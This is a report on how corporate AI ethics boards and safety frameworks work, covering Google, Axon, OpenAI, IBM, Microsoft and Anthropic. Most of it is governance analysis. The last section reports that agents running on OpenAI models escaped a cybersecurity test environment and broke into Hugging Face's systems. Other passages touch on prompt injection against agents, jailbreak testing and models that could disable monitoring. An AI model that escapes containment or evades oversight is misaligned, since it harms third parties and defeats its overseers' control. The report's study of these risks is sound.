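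Acquisti pulled out within a week to protest the way Google had set up the council. On April 1, thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove James over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (Inquirer Technology, 2019) reported that Gibbens's appointment had also revived concerns about military uses of AI. Google closed the council on April 4. In a statement quoted by Time, it said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

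The dispute was over who sat on the council, and its members had at most a few days to read any risk documents, so better documents could not have saved it. Choosing members more carefully might have helped. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with the time and expertise to select the first members.

The council also had little authority. Google wanted its members' "diverse perspectives to inform our work", and Walker did not promise that they would see products before launch or that the company would respond to their advice. The council closed over a dispute about its membership before anyone could test its authority. If it had survived, it might well have run into the problem that Axon's board faced three years later.

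### Axon's board and the taser drone

Axon's board was much better equipped. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, ran its meetings and research and wrote up its conclusions, according to Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members who later left credited the board with keeping facial recognition off Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

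The board spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan for a Taser weapon mounted on a drone or robot. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the device only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. Members commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force, and the evidence was mixed. They also drafted safeguards that would require Axon never to release a drone with an autonomous weapon, officers to attempt de-escalation, and police agencies to obtain legislative authorisation first.

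In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* explains that the majority took the safeguards seriously but thought some police agencies would fail to enforce them. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified controls for a responsible pilot and began a public report.

On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a different plan, to develop Taser drones that would be installed in schools and other public places and activated by AI-powered surveillance. The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

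Nine members resigned on June 6, but sources differ on how many members the board had. Schuett and colleagues give eleven, a figure from the board's 2019 report, while Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen. The resigning members gave twelve, which is the most convincing number because it matches the 8–4 vote.

Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said that he had meant to "initiate a conversation" and that the response had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations, or the publicity around them, brought about the pause after the vote had failed to, but members could use this form of pressure only once. By April 2023, Axon was again describing weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it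 bought a drone maker. It had not shipped any Taser drones as of its 2022–2023 annual report.

More documentation would have made little difference at Axon, because the ethics board lacked the authority to enforce its own procedure. The board had research, detailed safeguards and a clear majority, and the company knew its view. A rule requiring a new review for any new use would have been useful, since moving from armed police incidents to schools changed nearly every assumption behind the pilot. But the operating principles already required consultation, and Axon bypassed them.

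Axon then replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, about which it published less. An Axon executive vice president led the council, which advised on a limited number of products a year. Axon had not posted the council's operating principles or any reports from it. The Markup found that Axon also appeared to have removed mentions of the old board from its website, including the board's public reports.

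The old board's best-known success was also temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of facial recognition on body cameras in partnership with Axon, as Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

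### OpenAI's well-being council

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, published on October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a group of specialists in areas such as child development and digital mental health. Their job was to advise and ask questions. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote.

Hours later, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The council's members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them on this "Adult Mode" in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections. OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

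The company also had evidence for the second objection. At times, its age-detection system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that could have given up to 12 million of them access. An advisory board needs to see measurements like this, because managers can dismiss a general worry about teenagers more easily than an error rate reported by their own staff.

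OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, but the council was not the only source of pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes objections from staff and trouble filtering out illegal content. Some investors also asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests their concern may have been decisive. The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but nobody outside the company can say how much they influenced it.

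They have more clearly influenced smaller matters. OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents whose teenager might be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also says the company was working with the council's experts as it prepared a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

### Review boards inside organisations

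Most internal boards get no press coverage, so evidence about them has to come from people who work with them. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. They asked about algorithm review boards, their term for internal committees that oversee how an organisation develops and uses algorithms. Eight interviewees, including everyone who worked in health or the finance industry, were at organisations that had one.

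| Sector | What the board reviews | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to risk | None |
| Technology | Documentation | None |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Work that developers submit | None |
| Finance | Everything, in depth according to risk | Consensus |
| Finance | Everything, in depth according to risk | Consensus |

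Five of the eight boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. All five were in health or finance, where organisations were already used to regulation. One of the five reviewed only documentation. A finance interviewee said low-risk models were approved almost instantly and complex ones in two weeks to a month. Reviewing a tool connected to electronic health records could take more than a year.

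Ten interviewees said that fitting internal governance of AI into existing bodies or methods, such as a bank's risk management, helps it succeed. Six mentioned support from leaders, and three of them considered it the most important factor. The researchers paraphrased one interviewee as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." Thirteen people mentioned tension with profit, the most common obstacle. Seven said that colleagues saw governance as losing money because it slowed development.

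Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. The evidence for this is thin, because almost none of the interviewees could define success. Some organisations counted reviews or overdue findings, and one finance interviewee pointed to a lack of public failures, which could equally reflect luck. The researchers also sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI work, so eight out of 17 does not show how common such boards are.

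Some organisations rely on one person instead. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which 56% of more than 850 organisations left responsible AI compliance entirely to a chief data officer or someone in a similar role. Interviewees valued this arrangement's speed and clear responsibility, but worried about conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and disruption when the person leaves. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left less than a year after taking the job (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026).

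Current surveys do not count ethics boards separately. The closest figures come from Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), produced with UNESCO and covering almost 3,000 companies. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 40% reported that their board or a committee oversees AI. That figure includes ordinary boards of directors, so the share with a dedicated ethics board is probably much smaller.

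The same report suggests that many overseers lack impact assessments to review. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments, and fewer than one in ten conduct ethical or human rights assessments. If 40% have oversight and only 28% assess impacts, at least 12% of companies have oversight but conduct no impact assessments.

### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles or boards that serve mainly as public relations. Four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worried that organisations could use AI governance in this way. The most serious form of the criticism does not assume that anyone is insincere. A company picks the board's members, sets its questions and supplies its documents. It can take advice that is easy to follow, reject advice that is burdensome, and then cite the advice it took as proof that the board works.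 Lawmakers may conclude that they can leave the problem to the company. An honest, hard-working board is more convincing than a sham one because its members have better reputations.

Parts of Axon's history fit this account well. The company accepted advice from its ethics board for years, then bypassed the board on a project its chief executive cared about. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who worked with the board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such bodies was "itself a very problematic concept".

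Schuett and colleagues defend ethics boards as an additional "layer of defense". They accept that most boards support or duplicate work that others in the company do, but argue that duplication is worthwhile when the stakes are high. An adviser without a veto may still notice a hazard that others have missed or ask a question that management has avoided. Former members of Axon's ethics board also valued their "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of building, because it let them warn legislators and the public.

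Staff can also bring their concerns to a board. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. Because board members work for the company or have a contract with it, the engineer can show them confidential test results without leaking anything. The board members could then take the case to the directors' risk committee. This works only if employees know about the board and trust it, and at least one member has experience with such cases. Schuett and colleagues caution that a board could easily make things worse. An internal board whose members report to the same managers would offer the engineer little protection.

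The defence is convincing for boards whose members can publish their views or resign in public, as members of Axon's original board did. It is much weaker for a board like Axon's replacement council, because outsiders can't see its advice and so can't tell whether the council is ethics washing.

The two sides also disagree about whether a board adds to other checks or replaces them. An additional check helps only if engineers keep testing as carefully as before and lawmakers do not treat the board as a substitute for rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is important but "law needs to be a backstop", because commercial pressure can easily override nonbinding advice.

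## How boards review products and purchased models from documents

An ethics board can review far more products from documents than it could test itself, but someone has to choose which documents to send it. At IBM, that person usually works in the business unit that wants to build or sell the product.

### One proposed use at IBM

*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented service that sorts residents' phone photos of street damage for a city. Software finds the objects in each photo, classifies the problem as graffiti, broken glass or an open hydrant, and uses the phone's location to send the right repair crew. The paper uses this example to show what a city's ethics review board would want to know. If we suppose that a team at IBM wants to sell the service to cities, the example can also illustrate IBM's own process.

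The first reviewer is an AI ethics focal point, an employee trained to spot ethical problems in the unit's projects. According to IBM's five-year review of its board (2024), the assessment covers the type of data used to develop the technology, where and by whom it will be used, and whether it could have unintended secondary uses that cause harm. For the street service, the focal point might ask whether the training photos resemble the city's streets and whether residents or trained staff will take the pictures. The question about secondary uses is probably the most important, because a collection of photos with dates and locations could also show who was sleeping in a doorway or whose car was parked outside a clinic, and no accuracy test would reveal that problem.

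The focal point also checks the project against privacy law, IBM's principles and cases that the AI Ethics Board (now the Responsible Technology Board) has already reviewed, according to Reed in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, an article on IBM's website. The guidelines list uses that need the board's approval. Focal points can handle low-risk cases themselves. For higher-risk cases, they complete a formal risk assessment and send it to the board. A project office helps set the board's agenda.

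The reviewers then set guardrails, or conditions on the use. For the street service, these could include blurring faces in photos, deleting the photos after the repair and barring police from searching them. A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees the board and helps set IBM's strategy and tolerance for risk. The board's results are available to all employees, according to IBM (2023), so a team planning a similar use can learn from them.

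This arrangement depends heavily on the focal points. Reed, drawing on a case study by the research firm Gartner, explains that central review boards often cannot see how a business is really using AI. A focal point inside the unit can see this, but may feel pressure from colleagues who want to launch. If a focal point wrongly classes a project as low-risk, the board may never hear of it. A board could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the cases that focal points cleared.

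Outsiders cannot tell how strict IBM's process is, because the company does not publish how many uses its focal points assess, how many reach the board, how many the board refuses or what guardrails it imposes. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, since teams may drop bad ideas before review. The number of projects the board changed would be more informative.

In 2026, only 2.4% of IBM's shareholder vote supported a proposal for more disclosure about its models, according to Boardroom Alpha. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, had asked for a report on how IBM removes bias from its models and whether doing so makes them less accurate. IBM (2026) opposed the proposal, arguing that it had already published the information in its technical reports, model cards and submissions to a transparency index. The proposal did not ask for the ethics board's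 decisions, and its political framing may have put off investors who wanted to know more about IBM's reviews.

### FactSheets, the record behind a review

Neither a focal point nor a board can answer all these questions alone, because the facts are spread among the people who built the service. Richards and colleagues at IBM Research designed FactSheets to collect these facts. People in each role record facts as they work, and software can record some automatically.

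| Role | Facts they supply | Facts they need |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | The model's purpose, how to measure success, limits such as acceptable bias | Whether the model in use meets the business need |
| Data scientist | How they chose and changed the data, which algorithm they used | How others assembled the training data |
| Model validator | Independent test results, possibly on different data | Data selection and cleaning, accuracy and bias measures |
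| Operations engineer | How the model performs once in use | The performance measures that the business owner set |

The validator is especially useful to a board because a data scientist who has spent months improving a model has reasons to see it favorably. The validator can measure the model again and withhold approval.

The same model can have several FactSheets because its readers make different decisions. Richards and colleagues wrote a ten-question template for developers browsing a catalogue of free models. It covers a model's purpose, inputs, outputs and accuracy, and when it performs poorly. A developer could use the answers to decide whether the catalogue's object detector would suit the street service.

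A city's ethics board would need a different version. The board's sample template requires only the class of model the service uses, but detailed answers about data handling and compliance with the European Union's privacy law. It also requires a list of all possible bias problems, even if the training data contain no protected attributes such as race. In the street example, busy pavements might make damage harder to detect, so the service could send more repair crews to affluent neighbourhoods with emptier streets. Readers of the developer's version might miss this bias even if the detector's accuracy were reported correctly.

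To produce a template, a small team first interviews the people who will read the FactSheet and those who know the facts. The team drafts questions and tries to answer them, then has the people who did the work fill in the form. Readers say what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, and the team repeats the process for other audiences. The interviews matter because model developers tend to overestimate what readers know, and readers may not know what they need until someone asks. Richards and colleagues suggest starting with one 30-minute conversation per role.

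The paper reports experience using the method for nearly two dozen models but doesn't measure whether reviewers made better decisions. A field trial came later. Tailoring also has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Whoever prepares the board's version decides which facts to leave out, perhaps without knowing which ones the board would have cared about. Board members should therefore be able to open the full record behind their summary.

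### Records that software can read

Several versions of a document are easier to keep consistent if they all come from one structured file. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes such files, which IBM has released for its Granite 4.0 language models. They contain facts about the models and datasets in JSON, a text format that labels each item so that software can find it. Most model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, are ordinary text files. "Every model provider writes it differently," said Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, so a program cannot reliably extract the facts.

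With structured records, a company can generate model cards automatically and check models against its own rules. Suppose a bank uses 200 models and forbids any whose training data came with a noncommercial licence. If every record has a field for dataset licences, a program can check all 200 in seconds. If the bank later learns that attackers tampered with a dataset, it can use the same records to find which models used it.

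The longer-term aim is an AI bill of materials, modelled on manufacturers' parts lists. Software makers adopted these lists in the 2010s, first to track licences and later to find components with security flaws. A version for AI would cover models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Granite does not have a complete one yet, although Jain says most of the necessary metadata exists. IBM's engineers track the exact documents they used for training and most of the data they discarded, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

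A structured record makes facts easier to find but no more likely to be true. A program can use the record to check whether a licence permits commercial use, but the board still has to decide questions such as whether a city should keep photographs of people sleeping outdoors.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft starts with fixed triggers for review, where IBM's focal points begin with broader questions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) defines a use as sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

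- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty workplace safety alarm might
- restrict human rights, as computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

Fixed triggers leave a product team less room to argue that its project is harmless. Microsoft has also automated part of the sorting of generative AI projects. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements, with quality checks on the results. The triggers could still miss new kinds of risk, so in 2025 Microsoft started a separate program to examine capabilities that its formal policy might not yet cover, such as AI systems that remember users or operate a computer.

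Unlike IBM, Microsoft publishes figures on its caseload. The sensitive uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) or similarly autonomous systems. About 135 of the year's cases, or nearly 30%, were custom products, including roughly 28 in healthcare and life sciences and 13 in financial services.

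One of the cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a company's Microsoft 365 account. It qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three triggers mentions autonomy, so Microsoft seems to apply them broadly. Reviewers and the company's red team, which attacks products to find weaknesses, identified risks such as hidden instructions in material Cowork reads. The product team required user approval before Cowork could send or change content, unless the user had already given permission, and made it refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft says its tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks but gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how often an attack still works.

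The review of Copilot Health, which answers health questions using people's medical records and wearable data, dealt with the risk that a factually correct answer may be unsafe if the user has left something out. For example, someone who asks about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026, Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States, the group it had studied in its user research.

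In these cases, reviewers looked beyond accuracy, and their reviews led to specific limits on a product. But Microsoft chose the examples, and both products launched. Like IBM, Microsoft does not say how many uses it refused, though in 2023 it said it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The 1,900 submissions are good evidence that staff use the process, but without a count of refusals they are only weak evidence of how strict it is.

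Customers and reviewers see different documents. For years, Microsoft has published transparency notes that explain how its AI services work and where they fail. Its newer platform and application cards also cover safety components and how customers should use a product responsibly. The card for Cowork, for example, describes its intended uses and limitations. A business customer can use the card to plan its own checks, but it does not include the discussion that led to Cowork's release.

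### Judging someone else's model

Microsoft also deploys AI applications from other companies, and its internal rules now include a chapter on them. Staff start with the original developer's documentation and check whether the planned use is sensitive or falls into a restricted category, in which case they cannot deploy it. They then assess the risks of that use and write down the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead.

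Suppliers expect deployers to do much of the work. In opposing the shareholder proposal, IBM said that customers may build hundreds of products on a model such as Granite, and that its transparency helps them evaluate and address bias in those products. This division of labour is fair, since IBM cannot test products that do not exist yet, but it works only if the supplier's model card contains the information customers need.

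The problem is greatest for open-weight models. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and change the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 included safety-specific fields, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

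Those figures probably make the cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords to see which risks the cards covered, and counted 288 models under information security and 256 under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But "capabilities" was a keyword for both topics, so a card that only promoted a model's capabilities could have been counted as discussing weapons. The number of times a model was downloaded had almost no relationship with the number of governance keywords in its card, so a model's popularity is not good evidence that it is well documented.

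Chae and colleagues argue that model cards commonly leave out three kinds of information, one of which is lineage, meaning the other models that shaped this one. A developer may start from an existing model, train on text generated by another model, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up biases and patterns of refusal from these earlier models, and a buyer who doesn't know which ones were used can't check for the same faults.

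Cards also include too little about safety tuning, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Buyers need to know how the developer tuned the model and whether people or another AI judged the results. The third omission is how the model behaved when its safety was observed. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" applies to nearly every language model and doesn't show a buyer what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed.

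Their proposed safety card has a section for each of these. Under lineage, the developer names the base model and any others that influenced it, and estimates how much of the training data these models supplied. Under safety tuning, the developer states who or what provided the feedback at each stage of training. If an AI did, the developer names it and gives the proportion of its judgements that people checked.

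In the model card's section on behaviour, the developer reports what happened when testers made a harmful request directly, reworded it, presented it as fiction, built up to it over several messages, or used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards). The developer also states the size and date of the test and whether people or an AI judged the answers. Another entry covers how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, since the developer of an open-weight model can't stop users from trying. Anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card, because its findings apply only to the version tested.

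Better model cards alone would not make clear which uses a buyer is allowed. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' cards don't mention it, and most of the models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without restricting uses. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy would be legally enforceable. They propose rewriting the licence to include the policy, and linking both to the safety card.

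Long disclosures often go unread, and the model card template proposed by Chae and colleagues runs to several pages. They respond that model cards are for technically capable developers rather than ordinary consumers, and that they tried to keep the template manageable. This is less reassuring for an ethics board with few engineers. Parts of the template also don't meet their own demand for concrete findings. For example, a developer can tick a box marked "Avoids specific financial recommendations" without stating how often the model does so. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed card reduces misuse, and Chae and colleagues leave that question to future research.

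### A bank considers a chatbot

Suppose a bank's ethics board is considering a chatbot to answer customers' questions about accounts, fees and loans. The supplier fine-tuned an open-weight model (trained it further) on banking conversations and filled in the proposed safety card honestly. The board could still answer only some of its questions from the card.

| The board's question | What the supplier's card can answer | What the bank must check |
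|---|---|---|
| Which models shaped this one? | The base model and other known influences | Whether the card describes the version on offer |
| Can users talk it into harmful answers? | How often it refused, and which attacks worked | The same attacks on the finished chatbot, with the bank's instructions and documents |
| Does it recommend investments or loans? | Whether the supplier tested financial advice | How it talks about the bank's own products |
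| Is it right about fees and loan terms? | Nothing | Its answers to real customer questions |
| Does it serve some customers worse? | Results on general bias tests | Error rates for the bank's customers, such as those writing in a second language |
| Could it reveal private information? | Whether users can extract its hidden instructions | Whether one test customer can get another's account details |

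The contract may also need to cover matters in neither column, such as how long the supplier keeps customers' conversations and whether it must warn the bank before changing the model.

The bank's staff check the chatbot's answers about fees and loans by giving it 500 past customer questions in their usual proportions. It gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 4%. At that rate, 50,000 conversations a month with one question each would produce about 2,000 wrong answers.

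The chatbot wrongly answered 8 of the 50 questions from customers who were struggling to make payments (16%), compared with 12 of the other 450 (just under 3%). With only 50 questions, the true error rate for struggling customers could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, but even the low end is worrying when a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home.

The board could approve the chatbot on condition that it hands questions about missed payments to staff. If it recognised all of them, staff would take on about 5,000 conversations a month, and wrong answers would fall from 2,000 to about 1,200. The bank would also need to test how reliably the chatbot recognises these questions, because customers in trouble may begin by asking about something else. It might also start with a small pilot and have staff read a sample of the conversations. When the supplier releases a new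 version, the bank will have to rerun its 500 questions.

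## How frontier developers move from internal safety reports to release

The developer of a leading general-purpose model must decide whether to release it to millions of people whose requests can't all be predicted, and sometimes whether it is safe to keep training it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write internal safety documents for these decisions and publish parts of them. OpenAI's process faced a hard test in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the highest danger level in its own rules.

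### OpenAI's two reports

Those rules are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers only severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause harm on this scale: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A chatbot that gives struggling borrowers wrong answers falls outside the framework and needs some other kind of review.

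Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place during development.

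Before a deployment, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Because a determined attacker would work around refusals, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

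For the planned release, staff write a Safeguards Report in which they list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to specific safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

| Stage | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Safety Advisory Group | Find that the model has or hasn't reached a threshold, or ask for deeper study |
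| Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release |
| Decision | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Accept or reject the recommendation, and accept any residual risk |
| Oversight | Directors' Safety and Security Committee, and the full board | Demand information, review the decision and, in the board's case, reverse it |

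The group has a lot of discretion. Test scores don't settle its view on capability, because members also weigh how good the tests were. They also have to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard the framework doesn't quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

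If attackers got dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts, for instance, no one could tell from the framework whether that was acceptable. OpenAI does ask staff to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, so its internal reports may be much more precise than the public rules. But an outsider can't tell how strict the pass mark was, or whether staff chose it before they saw the results.

### Who can overrule whom

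The advisory group can't block a release. OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision and may do so without the group's participation, so members can't stop a launch by delaying their advice. Leadership also appoints the members and the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve one-year terms and leadership may reappoint them, so someone who kept advising against launches could lose their seat at the end of a term without anyone having to give a reason.

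This arrangement is defensible because a chief executive who rejects written advice is clearly responsible for what happens next. A committee vote would spread that responsibility among people who may not control the budget for fixing the problem. An override would also be hard to keep from staff, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

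The board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest formal check, but directors can use it only if they learn of a disagreement in time. The framework gives their committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. It does not require management to notify them before launching a model against the group's advice. Adding that requirement would take very little effort and make the board's power much more useful.

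OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This one applies to smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. But it depends partly on the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary document that OpenAI can rewrite, because it refers readers to an appendix there for details of how the company governs deployment.

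Accounts also differ on who now prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for the three tracked categories all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

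How a developer divides safety work among teams matters because the risks interact. A model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring meant to catch people asking about pathogens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a sufficiently autonomous model able to bypass technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Specialists in separate teams could each write an accurate report and still miss these interactions unless someone is responsible for reading the reports together.

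### Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI's two reports concern a particular deployment, whereas Anthropic's main document, the Risk Report, covers many models at once. According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, in which Anthropic sets itself detailed safety goals.

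Looking at the models together makes sense because small risks add up. Suppose a company has five models in use, and each has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. Reviewers who saw one model at a time might accept 1% five times without considering whether 4.9% was acceptable. But a periodic report can be out of date when a new model arrives. Anthropic's version 3.3, from May 2026, refined the rules for updating the assessment of an individual model between reports.

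Anthropic had already tried writing such a report for one model. Its earlier policy required a written case about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) once a model crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for the ability to automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

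Anthropic still published a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful threshold, since wrongly judging that a model has not crossed it does less damage if the company writes the safety analysis regardless. Anthropic released the "external-facing version", so here too the public record is incomplete.

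The definition of a threshold can matter as much as the tests. In the February rewrite, Anthropic described one AI research threshold as compressing two years of past progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of AI progress. These differ because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same scarce computers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of AI progress, so a model could double researchers' productivity and remain below the threshold.

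Later that month, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can appoint some of its directors. The trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. A company that commissions its own reviews can pick a friendly reviewer or decide not to have a review at all, and these powers address that weakness. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinions, but management appoints the people who decide whether to ask.

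The trust's new powers concern the report and do not include a vote on releases. Since a Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already deployed, a critical review might arrive months after customers began using them. It could still lead the company to add safeguards or withdraw a model. Anthropic has also clarified that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it, though this does not commit it to doing so.

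Outsiders can't easily judge how faithfully a company follows its own policy, but Anthropic has published some evidence about its first year under its policy. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. This can make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. An internal Capability Report had recorded these gaps, and the company believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

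Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but the same company found them, judged them nearly harmless and then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its employees may be better placed than outsiders to notice a breach. In March 2026 it published a policy, already in force internally, that gives them more channels for reporting noncompliance and a way to ask informally about possible violations.

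### Google's launch forum

Google's Launch Review has formal authority to approve model releases, while OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. As with any internal committee, management can take that authority away. Google's separate AGI Futures Council makes recommendations to management and the board.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google issued a model card and a companion safety report, whereas OpenAI puts both kinds of information in one long system card. A short card is more convenient for a developer choosing a model, but someone who reads only the card may miss the supporting evidence on severe risks. Readers of a long system card may also miss that evidence if they give up before reaching it. Anyone deploying Gemini for sensitive uses should read both the card and the safety report.

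### How Astra reached release

In the summer of 2026, before OpenAI had finished Astra, agents running on other OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

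A review just before release can offer reassurance about the product, but it cannot prevent harm during testing, when the model may be running without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI monitored the internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

The main steps towards Astra's release took less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
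|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports pauses in training and new safeguards, and plans changes to its framework |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra and publishes the system card |

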